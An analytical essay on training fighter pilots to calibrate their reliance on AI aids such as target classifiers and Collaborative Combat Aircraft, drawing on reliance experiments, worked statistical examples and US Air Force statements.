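Studies with groups as small as the published ones would almost never detect a difference between the Berlin rates. If 13 trained pilots and 13 untrained ones each received one wrong recommendation, and training really did cut acceptance from 20% to 5%, the difference would reach significance only about once in 20 attempts. Even if none of the 13 trained pilots accepted the error, their true acceptance rate could still be as high as 25%, which is above the rate for the untrained students.

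A study of 13 pilots can answer other questions. If 11 of them accepted a wrong recommendation, the true rate among similar pilots would almost certainly be above half, and an air force would know that it had a problem. If one pilot misreads a display in a way its designers thought impossible, that is enough to show that the mistake can happen. Small studies can also detect very large effects of training, as the study of 20 Dutch airline pilots did.

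Researchers can learn more from each pilot by measuring the same person many times. For example, they can compare each pilot before and after training, or with and without a display, which removes the differences between pilots from the comparison. If two ratings by the same pilot have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs about a quarter as many pilots in total as one that compares separate groups. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 32 pilots instead of 126.

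The other way is to give each pilot many recommendations. Ten decisions by one pilot tell the researcher less than one decision by each of ten pilots, because a careful pilot tends to be careful every time. If n pilots each make m decisions, and ρ measures how alike one pilot's decisions are, the decisions are worth about

n × m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With 13 pilots, ten wrong recommendations each and ρ at 0.3 (an invented figure), the 130 decisions are worth about 35. However many recommendations each pilot receives, the total can never exceed 43. To match 73 pilots who each make one decision, the researcher needs about 27 who each make ten.

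Neither method works for studying a pilot's first AI failure, which can happen only once. A before-and-after comparison also fails, because testing an untrained pilot with a wrong recommendation gives that pilot the experience the training is meant to provide. Studies of first failures therefore require separate groups, and all the large numbers in the table apply.

Borrowing data from students would reduce those numbers, but it could largely hide the possibility that the training works less well for pilots. Suppose a researcher combines the 44 trained Berlin students, who made two errors, with 13 trained pilots who made three. The combined error rate is 9%, well below the pilots' 23%, because the students outnumber the pilots by more than three to one. Borrowing from earlier groups of fighter pilots is safer, provided that they used a similar assistant.

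Under-reliance is much easier to measure, because an assistant that is usually right gives each pilot dozens of correct recommendations, and each is a chance to see whether the pilot rejects good advice. In the worked example at the start, training raised the share of correct recommendations that pilots rejected from 2% to 11%. Detecting that increase takes about 120 independent decisions in each group. If each pilot receives 90 correct recommendations and ρ is 0.1 (again invented), 14 pilots supply the equivalent of about 127 independent decisions. Two groups the size of Scielzo and Lin's could therefore show whether failure training makes fighter pilots reject good advice, but they are far too small to show whether it stops them from accepting bad advice.

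## Learning where a machine-learning assistant fails

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers scripted the aid's errors. The Berlin psychologists knew which diagnosis would be wrong and which readings would contradict it, because they had written the simulation. Nobody has a complete list of the errors a machine-learning classifier will make, because it derives its own rules from examples. Engineers discover many of its errors only by testing it, and they can test only the situations they think of.

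### Why these errors are hard to simulate

Suppose engineers train a target classifier on thousands of radar recordings, nearly all of aircraft flying at about the same height as the sensor. The classifier does well on such contacts, but when a contact is far below the pilot, it often confuses a hostile fighter with a friendly type of similar size. Its error rates are the same as those of the earlier classifier that had trouble with jamming, but five in every 100 contacts are now far below the pilot, instead of five that are jamming.

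The label doesn't show the pilot this gap in the training data. A confidence score would help if it dropped whenever the input was unfamiliar, but the evidence from language models is discouraging. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that these models often present invented content in the same fluent, assured wording as facts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers. A radar classifier is a different kind of software, so an air force would have to measure how informative its scores are.

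An enemy can also provoke the errors. If hostile pilots learn of the weakness and fly low, 30 of every 100 contacts might be far below. The classifier's overall error rate would rise from 1% to about 4.7% without any change to the software. Retraining it on recordings of low-flying aircraft may fix that weakness and create another.

Instructors have no fully satisfactory way to stage a machine-learning classifier's errors. If they write wrong labels into a scenario, pilots learn where the scenario designer thinks the classifier fails. If they run the real classifier in the simulator, it processes simulated radar returns, which may lack the details that cause errors in flight or may cause errors that would not occur in flight. Replaying recorded flights in which the classifier went wrong avoids both problems, but works only for errors that somebody has already found.

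### Using a tool after watching it fail

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues recruited 577 American adults online and showed each of them ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five attempts, and the researchers placed these failures on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

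Participants who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Someone interested only in the average payoff would bid 50 cents multiplied by the expected chance of success, so these bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, while the tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The low bids don't prove under-reliance, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability. But the tool's success rate fell by almost half between the first group and the last, while bids fell by less than a quarter.

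Participants bid slightly less after failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) than after failures on complex ones (25 cents), but the gap could be due to chance. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, because they are more surprising. An exploratory analysis found this pattern only among people who seldom read or watch anything about AI.

These results show how far people lowered their reliance overall, but not whether they learned the pattern. Someone who had learned it would bid high on the diagrams the tool draws well and low on the rest, and could have the same average bid as someone who had learned nothing. Anthis and colleagues suggest varying how easily people can notice the pattern. Their participants saw the diagrams in rough order of difficulty, which made the pattern fairly obvious. To notice such a pattern, a pilot would have to think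 of comparing the heights of several mislabelled contacts, perhaps over many sorties.

### Quiz players and their AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, an agent could answer by itself unless the team had muted it, which is a little like letting a CCA act on its own. On others, the team answered first, then saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before making the final decision. The questions were partly designed to exploit known weaknesses of AI, so the players faced something closer to an adversary than participants do in most experiments.

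Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, but only 9% of the mutings came at the best moment. 73% came too late, and the 18% that came too early were about ten questions early in a game of 20. Over-reliance was therefore common but usually brief, and the rare cases of under-reliance lasted much longer.

When the teams reviewed advice, they switched from a right answer to a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time and failed to switch from a wrong answer to a right suggestion 3.9% of the time. These rates count only cases where the team and an agent disagreed at first, so they are not comparable with the simple rates used earlier. Teams did much worse when one agent repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one, failing to switch 64.5% of the time. A pilot whose mistaken guess matches the classifier's label may be similarly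 hard to persuade, even when a controller gives the correct identification.

The players learned which agent to believe. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time in the early rounds and 75% in the later ones. General suspicion of the agents can't explain that improvement. However, learning which of two agents is better is easier than learning when a single agent errs. The questions also had a different theme in each round, so the later choices may have been easier. Teams muted agents up to 30% more on topics such as music, where the agents did badly, which is some evidence that they learned the agents' weaknesses by topic.

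### Information shown beside the advice

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied what people saw beside an AI's prediction but did not train them. One experiment gave visual pattern puzzles to 100 people, 80 of whom had AI support. Another gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test. In both, the AI was right on six problems in ten.

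| Task and information shown | Right predictions rejected | Wrong predictions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI-written explanation | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, probability of each answer | 24.2% | 37.5% |
| Logic, prediction alone | 37.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic, AI-written explanation | 10.8% | 47.5% |
| Logic, expert's explanation | 31.7% | 36.2% |
| Logic, probability of each answer | 45.0% | 35.0% |

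To correct a wrong prediction, a person had to reject it and find the right answer, so the last column understates how often people recognized the error. On the logic questions, the AI-written explanations improved both rates, so they helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. On the visual puzzles, people shown these explanations corrected the fewest errors, but the differences between displays could be due to chance. In a smaller study of 27 people, explanations of the visual puzzles raised confidence without raising accuracy.

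A reader can check a verbal argument line by line, but it is hard to check a sentence about why a radar return looks friendly against the return itself. Text beside a target label might therefore make a pilot more confident without making the pilot more accurate. When Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came on questions where the model's suggestion was right, and people did not get significantly better at overruling it when it was wrong.

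### Feedback and examples of errors

The clearest test of feedback comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the third, 420 psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions and then received a language model's advice on five of them. For the first four, the researchers had the model support either the right answer every time or the wrong one every time. Some students, chosen at random, learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth, the model always recommended a wrong answer to a question the student had confidently answered correctly.

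| Students who gave up the right answer | After four right recommendations | After four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the students did not respond to the model's record, and the differences in those rows could be due to chance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment without explicit feedback on AI recommendations, also reports no learning over time in the aggregate. These results strengthen the case for telling pilots after each sortie which recommendations were right. But feedback also made students in the conversation groups more likely to accept a wrong answer after a run of right ones, 67% against 38%. An error-free course with careful debriefs could therefore train pilots to over-rely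 on the AI. The one-line hints, which most resemble a label on a display, had much less influence.

The students seem to have learned how far to trust the model in general. In the first experiment, everyone received feedback and finished with a question they felt unsure about. Students adopted the model's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. Feedback had changed how much they accepted the model's answers but had not helped them judge whether a particular answer was right.

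Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn when an AI is likely to be wrong if its errors come with a visible sign. On each of 50 trials, 200 people recruited online saw coloured dots for a second, then an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence. They said whether they thought the AI was right, and found out at once. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help. When higher confidence meant higher accuracy, over-reliance fell from 48% in the first ten trials to 18% in the last ten, and under-reliance fell from 28% to 10%. If people had merely become more suspicious, they would have rejected more right answers.

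The AI was wrong half the time, so each person saw about 25 errors in a nine-minute task. With a classifier that errs once in 100 labels, a pilot would need to see about 2,500 labels to encounter as many errors. Instructors could present errors faster by inflating the failure rate, but that has the drawback already discussed.

Teaching people the pattern in words is quicker. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use a language model for each of 20 questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen got better at predicting its failures. However, the second test used the same questions, and there was no comparison group, so the result doesn't show that the lesson carries over to new cases. People also applied the descriptions where they didn't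 fit, and their accuracy on moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) found that such teaching made people more accurate when an image-recognition model assisted them, but not when a language model did. The image-recognition result is more relevant to a target classifier.

People can learn when an AI errs, but the best evidence comes from a task with one printed cue and immediate feedback. Where the cue was unclear or feedback was missing, they mostly accepted less of the AI's advice, right or wrong, or did not adjust. Nearly all the participants were students or people paid small sums online, and they faced no physical danger. Li and Steyvers's participants decided quickly, but they, like the others, had no second task. A pilot may learn the pattern just as well in a classroom but fail to think of it in the ten seconds before a shot. Practice with one kind of error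 may also give little protection against another, as with the AutoCAMS students.

### After a software update

In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues proposed that people who work with an AI form a mental model of its error boundary, which separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. An update can move that boundary, so even a more accurate version can make the person and the AI perform worse as a team if it errs where the person has learned to trust it.

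Suppose engineers fix the target classifier's trouble with low-flying contacts, but the new version confuses aircraft in close formation. These aircraft make up 5 of every 100 contacts, and the new version gets 12% of them wrong. It makes 0.2 errors on the other 95, so the classifier's total falls from 1 error per 100 contacts to 0.8. The table uses the same costs as the jamming example.

| Contacts the pilot checks | Seconds lost per 100 contacts, old version | New version |
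|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 320 |
| The five far below | 185 | about 340 |
| The five in close formation | about 420 | 153 |

The software now makes a fifth fewer errors, but the pilot who learned its old weakness loses almost twice as much time as before, and slightly more than a pilot who checks nothing. The pilot would be slow to correct this through experience, because at 20 labels a sortie a formation error would appear only about once in eight sorties.

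None of the experiments described here replaced an AI with a new version after people had learned the old one's weaknesses, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. Stringham and colleagues do show how much weaknesses can differ between models. On a set of school mathematics problems, they looked for topics where a model got at least one answer in three wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Users of a better model may have less to learn, but what they learn may cover a smaller share of its errors. If low-flying contacts had accounted for only 11% of the old classifier's errors, checking them would have saved the pilot about ten seconds out of 400.

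Old expectations can also be hard to give up. In one version of Li and Steyvers's task, the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was high. After 30 trials with feedback, 44% of participants in that version still judged poorly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions. The participants had arrived expecting high confidence to mean accuracy and had not learned this from an earlier version of the AI, but pilots who have relied on a cue for a year may find it at least as hard to abandon.

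Pilot retraining after a software update should therefore concentrate on what has changed. Engineers can run both versions on the same recorded contacts and list those that only the new one gets wrong. Instructors can then replay a few of these, mixed with contacts from the old weak spot that the software now labels correctly, and tell pilots what each contact really was. Without the corrected cases, pilots would keep making checks they no longer need. A briefing may have to suffice when engineers retrain the software between flights, as they did in Project Overwatch, but Stringham's participants show how easily people misapply a description. Pilots should keep their skill at comparing a label with the radar picture after any update, as long as the sensors stay the same.

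An air force may do better to delay an update if it has no time to retrain its pilots. In the example, pilots who know the old version's weakness lose 185 seconds per 100 contacts with it and about 340 with its replacement. Updating becomes the better choice once the enemy exploits the old weakness. If 30 contacts in 100 are flying low and the pilot checks them all, the pilot loses about 580 seconds with the old version and about 450 with the new one, even though these are the wrong contacts to check with the new version.

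## What air forces have said about training pilots to trust autonomy

The US Air Force plans to continually update the software on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), so its pilots will face this retraining problem with hundreds of aircraft. ExecutiveGov reports that Anduril and General Atomics won production contracts in June 2026. The Air Force's goal for 2032 is 500 CCAs, and it eventually wants 1,000.

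Testing has moved quickly since then. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reported that Anduril's YFQ-44A carried out its first live-fire test in July, against a simulated target. In October, an F-22 pilot controlled the aircraft in flight. In November, CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics for combat beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. On 3 December, two YFQ-44As and two of General Atomics' YFQ-42As left Nevada for Florida to join Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, expect the first operational CCAs towards the end of the decade, which leaves a few years to design the pilots'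 training.

In December, at the military simulation and training conference I/ITSEC, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that data from CCAs could overwhelm the people commanding them. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that the Air Force has not made clear how many aircraft one pilot will manage, and that figures from three to eight have circulated. If each CCA sent one proposal a minute and the pilot took five seconds to check each one, three aircraft would take up 15 seconds of every minute and eight would take up 40.

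Cropsey's remedy is an interface as simple as a phone's. That would reduce workload, but if the interface hid evidence that contradicts the software, pilots' checks would expose fewer errors. A simple screen should therefore still show at least the one or two readings most likely to reveal a mistake.

### Trust through repetition

The fullest official account of how pilots will come to trust CCAs comes from a panel of three officers in February 2026. The Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) published a transcript of the panel made with AI, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026), a summary by a retired general, agrees with the transcript on the main points.

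All three officers said trust comes from repetition. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how the service will use CCAs. He said pilots come to trust the software when it repeatedly does what they expect. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase of fighters, gave an example from the design of the control tablet. The first pilots to try it wanted to see every piece of information and control every detail. After watching the software do a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it broad orders, much as a quarterback calls plays. Helfrich said he had expected this change and was pleased to see it.

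The pilots behaved much as the Berlin researchers' trusting loop predicts. They may have been right to ask for less, but that depends on how often the software erred in those runs and how difficult the conditions were, and Helfrich described neither. If a pilot saw 300 runs without an error, the belief model used earlier, with a starting estimate of 5%, would put the expected error rate at about 0.3%, the level at which checking is no longer worthwhile even for labels that bear on a shot. But if the true error rate were 1%, a pilot would still see 300 runs without an error about one time in 20. If all 300 runs took place in easy conditions, the pilot would also learn almost nothing from them about how the software performs under jamming.

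Building trust is different from calibrating it. An air force that measured only whether trust had risen would count the request for less information as a success even if the software wasn't reliable enough to justify that trust. It would also tend to see a planted error as a setback, because the error might lower trust.

The Air Force could test whether pilots' trust follows the software's performance. The day before the panel, a YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's software and switched to a second company's system without landing. Pilots could fly the same simulated mission with both systems, and engineers could count each system's errors. If one system erred three times as often and the pilots checked both equally, their trust would not be following performance, however high that trust was.

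Pilots who never use the tablet also have to judge how much to rely on a CCA. Jensen gave the example of a strike by 150 aircraft, in which every pilot has to trust the autonomous aircraft to stay in their assigned blocks of airspace. A pilot who relied on a CCA too much would fail to watch it as it drifted towards their own block, while one who relied on it too little would keep so far away that the formation lost the benefit of having it. A simulated CCA that occasionally left its block would train these pilots too.

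Jensen also expects that dozens of people may interact with one CCA during a mission. A pilot who takes over an aircraft after it has misread two orders will not know about the errors unless the previous controller mentions them. Instructors could simulate such errors before the handover and see whether the first pilot reports them.

### Practice in simulators and exercises

Jensen's unit started as a detachment in 2023 and became the equivalent of a squadron in 2025. It planned to run realistic simulations and then verify the results in live flight experiments, according to AVweb's *U.S. Air Force Activates Experimental Operations Unit*. Failure training needs the same verification, because pilots should practise on errors that the real software makes. Helfrich said that the software had behaved in flight as it had in simulation, although engineers were still learning to account for wind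 and wind shear. Agreement on ordinary flights doesn't show that the simulator reproduces rare mistakes.

Frank Kendall, secretary of the Air Force under President Biden, has made the most developed public argument for simulation. At a July 2026 roundtable covered by Military Times, he argued that pilots have to build a basis for trust over time. He said the best tool for learning to use CCAs was a simulator with pilots in the cockpits, because it allows far more trials than flying does. In the simulations he described, pilots with CCAs were beating those without them and losing no crewed fighters.

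The number of trials is the strongest part of Kendall's case, because a simulator can give a pilot enough recommendations in a few days to include even rare errors. Winning teaches pilots that CCAs are worth having, but it is a less useful lesson because a team can win despite several bad proposals from its software, and nobody may mention them afterwards. Cropsey also wants the trials and errors to happen in virtual space before lives are at risk. He was describing experiments in which errors occur on their own, and neither man is reported as proposing that instructors introduce them deliberately.

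Kendall also worried that the Air Force might use early setbacks at Red Flag, its main large air-combat exercise, as an excuse to "retreat" from CCAs, which would be under-reliance by a whole air force. He was optimistic, though, that enthusiastic operators and institutional support would prevent it.

Commanders could guard against it by estimating beforehand how many failures to expect. Suppose CCAs carry out 90% of orders properly and an exercise includes 40 orders. On average, four orders would fail. If failures are independent, the chance of having none is 1.5%, and eight or more would happen about once in 24 exercises. A commander who had written this down would have no reason to give up after three failures and a good reason to stop and investigate after ten. Investigating matters because the enthusiasm that keeps people from abandoning a programme can also lead them to explain away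 a real fault.

The exercises so far seem to have focused on operating the aircraft. In July 2026, the unit flew YFQ-44As from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Airmen practised servicing, refuelling, loading weapons and relaunching, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The YFQ-44As also flew with crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios. Earlier in the technology's development, an F-16C pilot and an F-15E crew each controlled two XQ-58A drones during an air-combat training event in Florida, according to Hodges's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*.

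Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, said before Emerald Flag that small steps like this exercise build "intangibles like trust in the CCA", and that such lessons would be as valuable as learning whether the radio works. Reliance is easier to score than trust, because the tablet could log each proposal a pilot accepted or rejected, and analysts could later work out which proposals were sound.

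The Air Force's operational testers could do the analysis. According to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*, they observed the Creech exercise under a new, faster process, and their commander said that exercises run by warfighters can supply data for fielding decisions much earlier than usual. An exercise with so few CCAs and pilots could reveal a serious problem but could not show whether a kind of training works.

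The US Navy might be able to run a test of planted errors in its Joint Simulation Environment, a network of classified, high-fidelity simulators. F-35 pilots have practised tactics there with the Navy's planned CCAs, according to Naval Aviation News' *F-35 Pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* (2026). The centre that runs it hosts hundreds of pilots a year, according to NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, and further sites are under development at Fallon, Nellis and Edwards. One year's visitors might supply the 130 to 180 pilots the test needs, if each met a single plausible wrong recommendation in a session about something else.

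### Manuals and surprising behaviour

Jensen told the February panel that someone had asked his unit whether it needed a guidebook and a training syllabus for the control tablet, and that he had responded by asking whether they had a manual for their smartphone. He was talking about the interface, and a good interface shouldn't need a thick manual. But a pilot who can easily send an order may still not know when the aircraft will misinterpret it, and pilots do need to be taught that.

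Jensen made a better comparison at the same event, saying that his unit treats the software much like a student pilot. It first has to stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, and it gets harder tasks as confidence in it grows. Flying instructors know which mistakes are common at each stage of training, so they watch students more closely at some moments than at others. A pilot who supervised a CCA in that way would be close to calibrated reliance.

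Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, was less definite about the course. When the moderator asked how the service would train people as the autonomy changed, he said it was "not there yet" and that giving the aircraft to the experimental unit would help it find out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports that officials also want to see how pilots respond to the aircraft in exercises.

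In the War on the Rocks article *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who flew early trials of collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) reports that Air Combat Command, which trains and equips US fighter units, has drafted three volumes of flying manuals for CCAs. The aircraft are also covered by Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to the test pilot, neither the manuals nor the directive teaches operators to judge whether an aircraft that surprises them is "smart or broken".

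On its first live flight in one of the aircraft, the autonomy software had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area and choose which way to turn to stay there. It made an inappropriate turn, so the test pilot stepped in and ordered a heading that the team had planned in advance. Traditional procedures treat any unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, which worked well that day. But engineers build these agents to find solutions that people may not anticipate, and the test pilot fears that operators under stress will reject whatever they don't understand.

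That would be under-reliance, and an invented example shows how much harm it could do. A CCA carries out 100 orders. It does 80 as the pilot expects and surprises the pilot on the other 20, doing 15 of them well and 5 badly. In the table, each good action that the pilot wrongly overrides counts as one unit of harm.

| Pilot's response to a surprise | Bad actions allowed | Good actions overridden | Harm if a bad action also costs 1 | Harm if a bad action costs 5 |
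|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides every one | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Overrides none | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Judges each, with some mistakes | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Failure injection could easily train pilots to behave as in the first row. If every surprise in the simulator is a planted error, pilots will learn to treat surprises as faults and will still get a perfect record on the course. Instructors therefore also need to include correct actions that look wrong. For example, a CCA might turn away from the pilot's target because it has found a better firing position.

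Developers may already have examples of both failures that nobody thought of writing into a scenario and odd manoeuvres that worked. Kendall recalled a flight in an F-16 modified to fly with AI, whose testers collected data in the air and could run a million simulations overnight to adjust the software before the next day's flight. Simulations on that scale would contain both kinds of example. Since a bad manoeuvre can succeed by luck, engineers would need to repeat each odd manoeuvre many times before instructors used it as an example of good judgement.

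The test pilot proposes a manual for supervising agents that would apply to every aircraft using the same software. It would grade tasks by how hard they are for the software, express the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare. The checking rule uses similar quantities.

Grading tasks by their difficulty for the software would also change which errors instructors plant. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human pilot adjusts the route without much thought, but an agent may start cutting across the area to cover more ground. The test pilot suggests that an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same job in an area of another shape. A scenario designer who judged difficulty by human experience would probably plant errors in the complicated strike mission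 and not in the oddly shaped patrol area.

A test pilot who reviewed the draft manuals dismisses telling operators to "expect the unexpected" as too vague to be worth writing down. This is one pilot's opinion about software still in testing, and outsiders can't compare the criticism with the drafts. A manual that gave even rough error rates by task would help instructors much more than a general warning, though the rates would need recalculating after every significant update.

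### Debriefing the aircraft

The Air Force has said more about debriefing the software than about training the pilot. Jensen explained that a flight leader normally keeps asking a wingman why something happened until they trace it to a mistake in perception, decision or execution. He wants to debrief a CCA the same way. Having engineers search through code in the corner would not work in a pilots' debrief, so his unit is working on tools with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and others. He would like to ask a large language model what the aircraft did at a given moment and why.

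The pilot would need to respond differently to each of the three causes on the next flight. If the aircraft misperceived a contact, the pilot should compare its labels with another sensor's in similar conditions. If it made a poor decision, the pilot can include a limit in the next order. If it decided well but flew badly, the pilot should watch its track.

Helfrich's engineers are still finding out which commands and which parts of the software's logic they can extract for a debrief. If the record is incomplete, a language model may fill the gaps with a plausible but false explanation that leads the pilot to check the wrong things, as in the jamming example. Instructors could test the model by planting errors, since they would know the true cause of each. Even if it identified the right cause of 45 out of 50, its true accuracy could be as low as 78%, so pilots would need to check the debrief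 as well.

Jensen's ideal is that a pilot complains to the company about something the aircraft did, and the aircraft flies differently the next morning. He said this might be some way off. Epperson added that because the control software follows a common design, an F-22 pilot should be able to use an updated CCA at once. But an unchanged screen won't show the pilot that the aircraft's weaknesses have changed.

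A tool that explains the aircraft's actions will not, by itself, reveal the pilot's mistakes, such as cancelling a sound manoeuvre. Epperson said that debriefing the humans would matter just as much, though he was talking about learning new tactics.

### What the published plans leave out

The table compares the US Air Force's public statements with an experimental course at the French air force academy, in which volunteers judged statements presented as proposals from drones. The French course was a study rather than a syllabus in regular use, but it is the closest example here with published details.

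| Point of comparison | US Air Force CCA programme | French academy's experimental course |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted in training | No statement described here mentions it | Yes |
| Kinds and frequency | Unknown | Wrong statements about where a target lay, half of the total |
| Pilots forewarned | Unknown | Yes, participants had to judge every statement |
| Debrief after an error | Planned tools to explain what the aircraft did | Right answer shown after each judgement |
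| Over-reliance and under-reliance both measured | Unknown | No, a single combined error rate |

The American entries could change if the service released a syllabus. "Unknown" does not mean that nobody is doing the work, since instructors at Nellis may already plant errors without saying so. In public, though, officials talk about building trust, and none of the statements above includes a way to tell when pilots have too much trust.

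On the evidence given here, every row of the comparison is unknown for both the US Navy's programme and Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which was developed first for the Royal Australian Air Force. The Ghost Bat flew in Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific, in 2026, with the American experimental unit involved. The comparison does not cover British or German training plans, so it can't show whether either country has gone further.

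American choices are likely to spread to allies. Dutch air force personnel attended the Creech exercise because the two countries are working on semi-autonomous systems that can share data. The test pilot expects allies that start their own programmes to adopt the decisions made now by default. If the first American syllabus includes only successful repetitions, other air forces may copy it along with the software.

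### Secrecy and publication

The case for keeping particular errors secret is strong. A list of planted errors drawn from real tests would reveal the software's known weaknesses to an enemy who obtained it, and the enemy could provoke those errors on purpose, like the low-flying pilots in the earlier example. FlightGlobal explains that the Joint Simulation Environment exists partly because switching on an F-35's sensors in an open exercise could let adversaries record its emissions and work out its limits. Even the rate at which trained pilots accept wrong labels would help an enemy decide whether deception was worth the investment.

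Trevithick and Altman report that when the CCAs left for Emerald Flag, an Air Force spokesperson cited operational security and would give no further details of the journey. ExecutiveGov reports that the October F-22 flight included manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, but doesn't specify them.

Secrecy also protects weak training from criticism. Most of the officials who describe pilots' growing trust are responsible for making the programme succeed, and its funding depends on that success. MeriTalk reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill to cut CCA research funding by nearly $137 million for 2027, while the White House asked for nearly $1 billion to start buying the aircraft. These officials would have little reason to announce that pilots accepted half of the wrong recommendations in a test. Outside researchers could point out flaws in such a test, such as too few pilots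 or no record of how often they rejected good advice, but only if they knew how it worked.

Most of the information needed to judge whether this training works would reveal little about the aircraft. An air force could publish the number of pilots, how it assigned them to groups, how many recommendations each received, how long after training it tested them, and how much their rates of accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting correct ones changed. It could keep the scenarios, the sensor conditions and the absolute rates classified, and let a few cleared reviewers check them against the public summary. It could also share the full results with allies that fly the same software, and together they would have enough pilots to run larger trials than any single squadron can.
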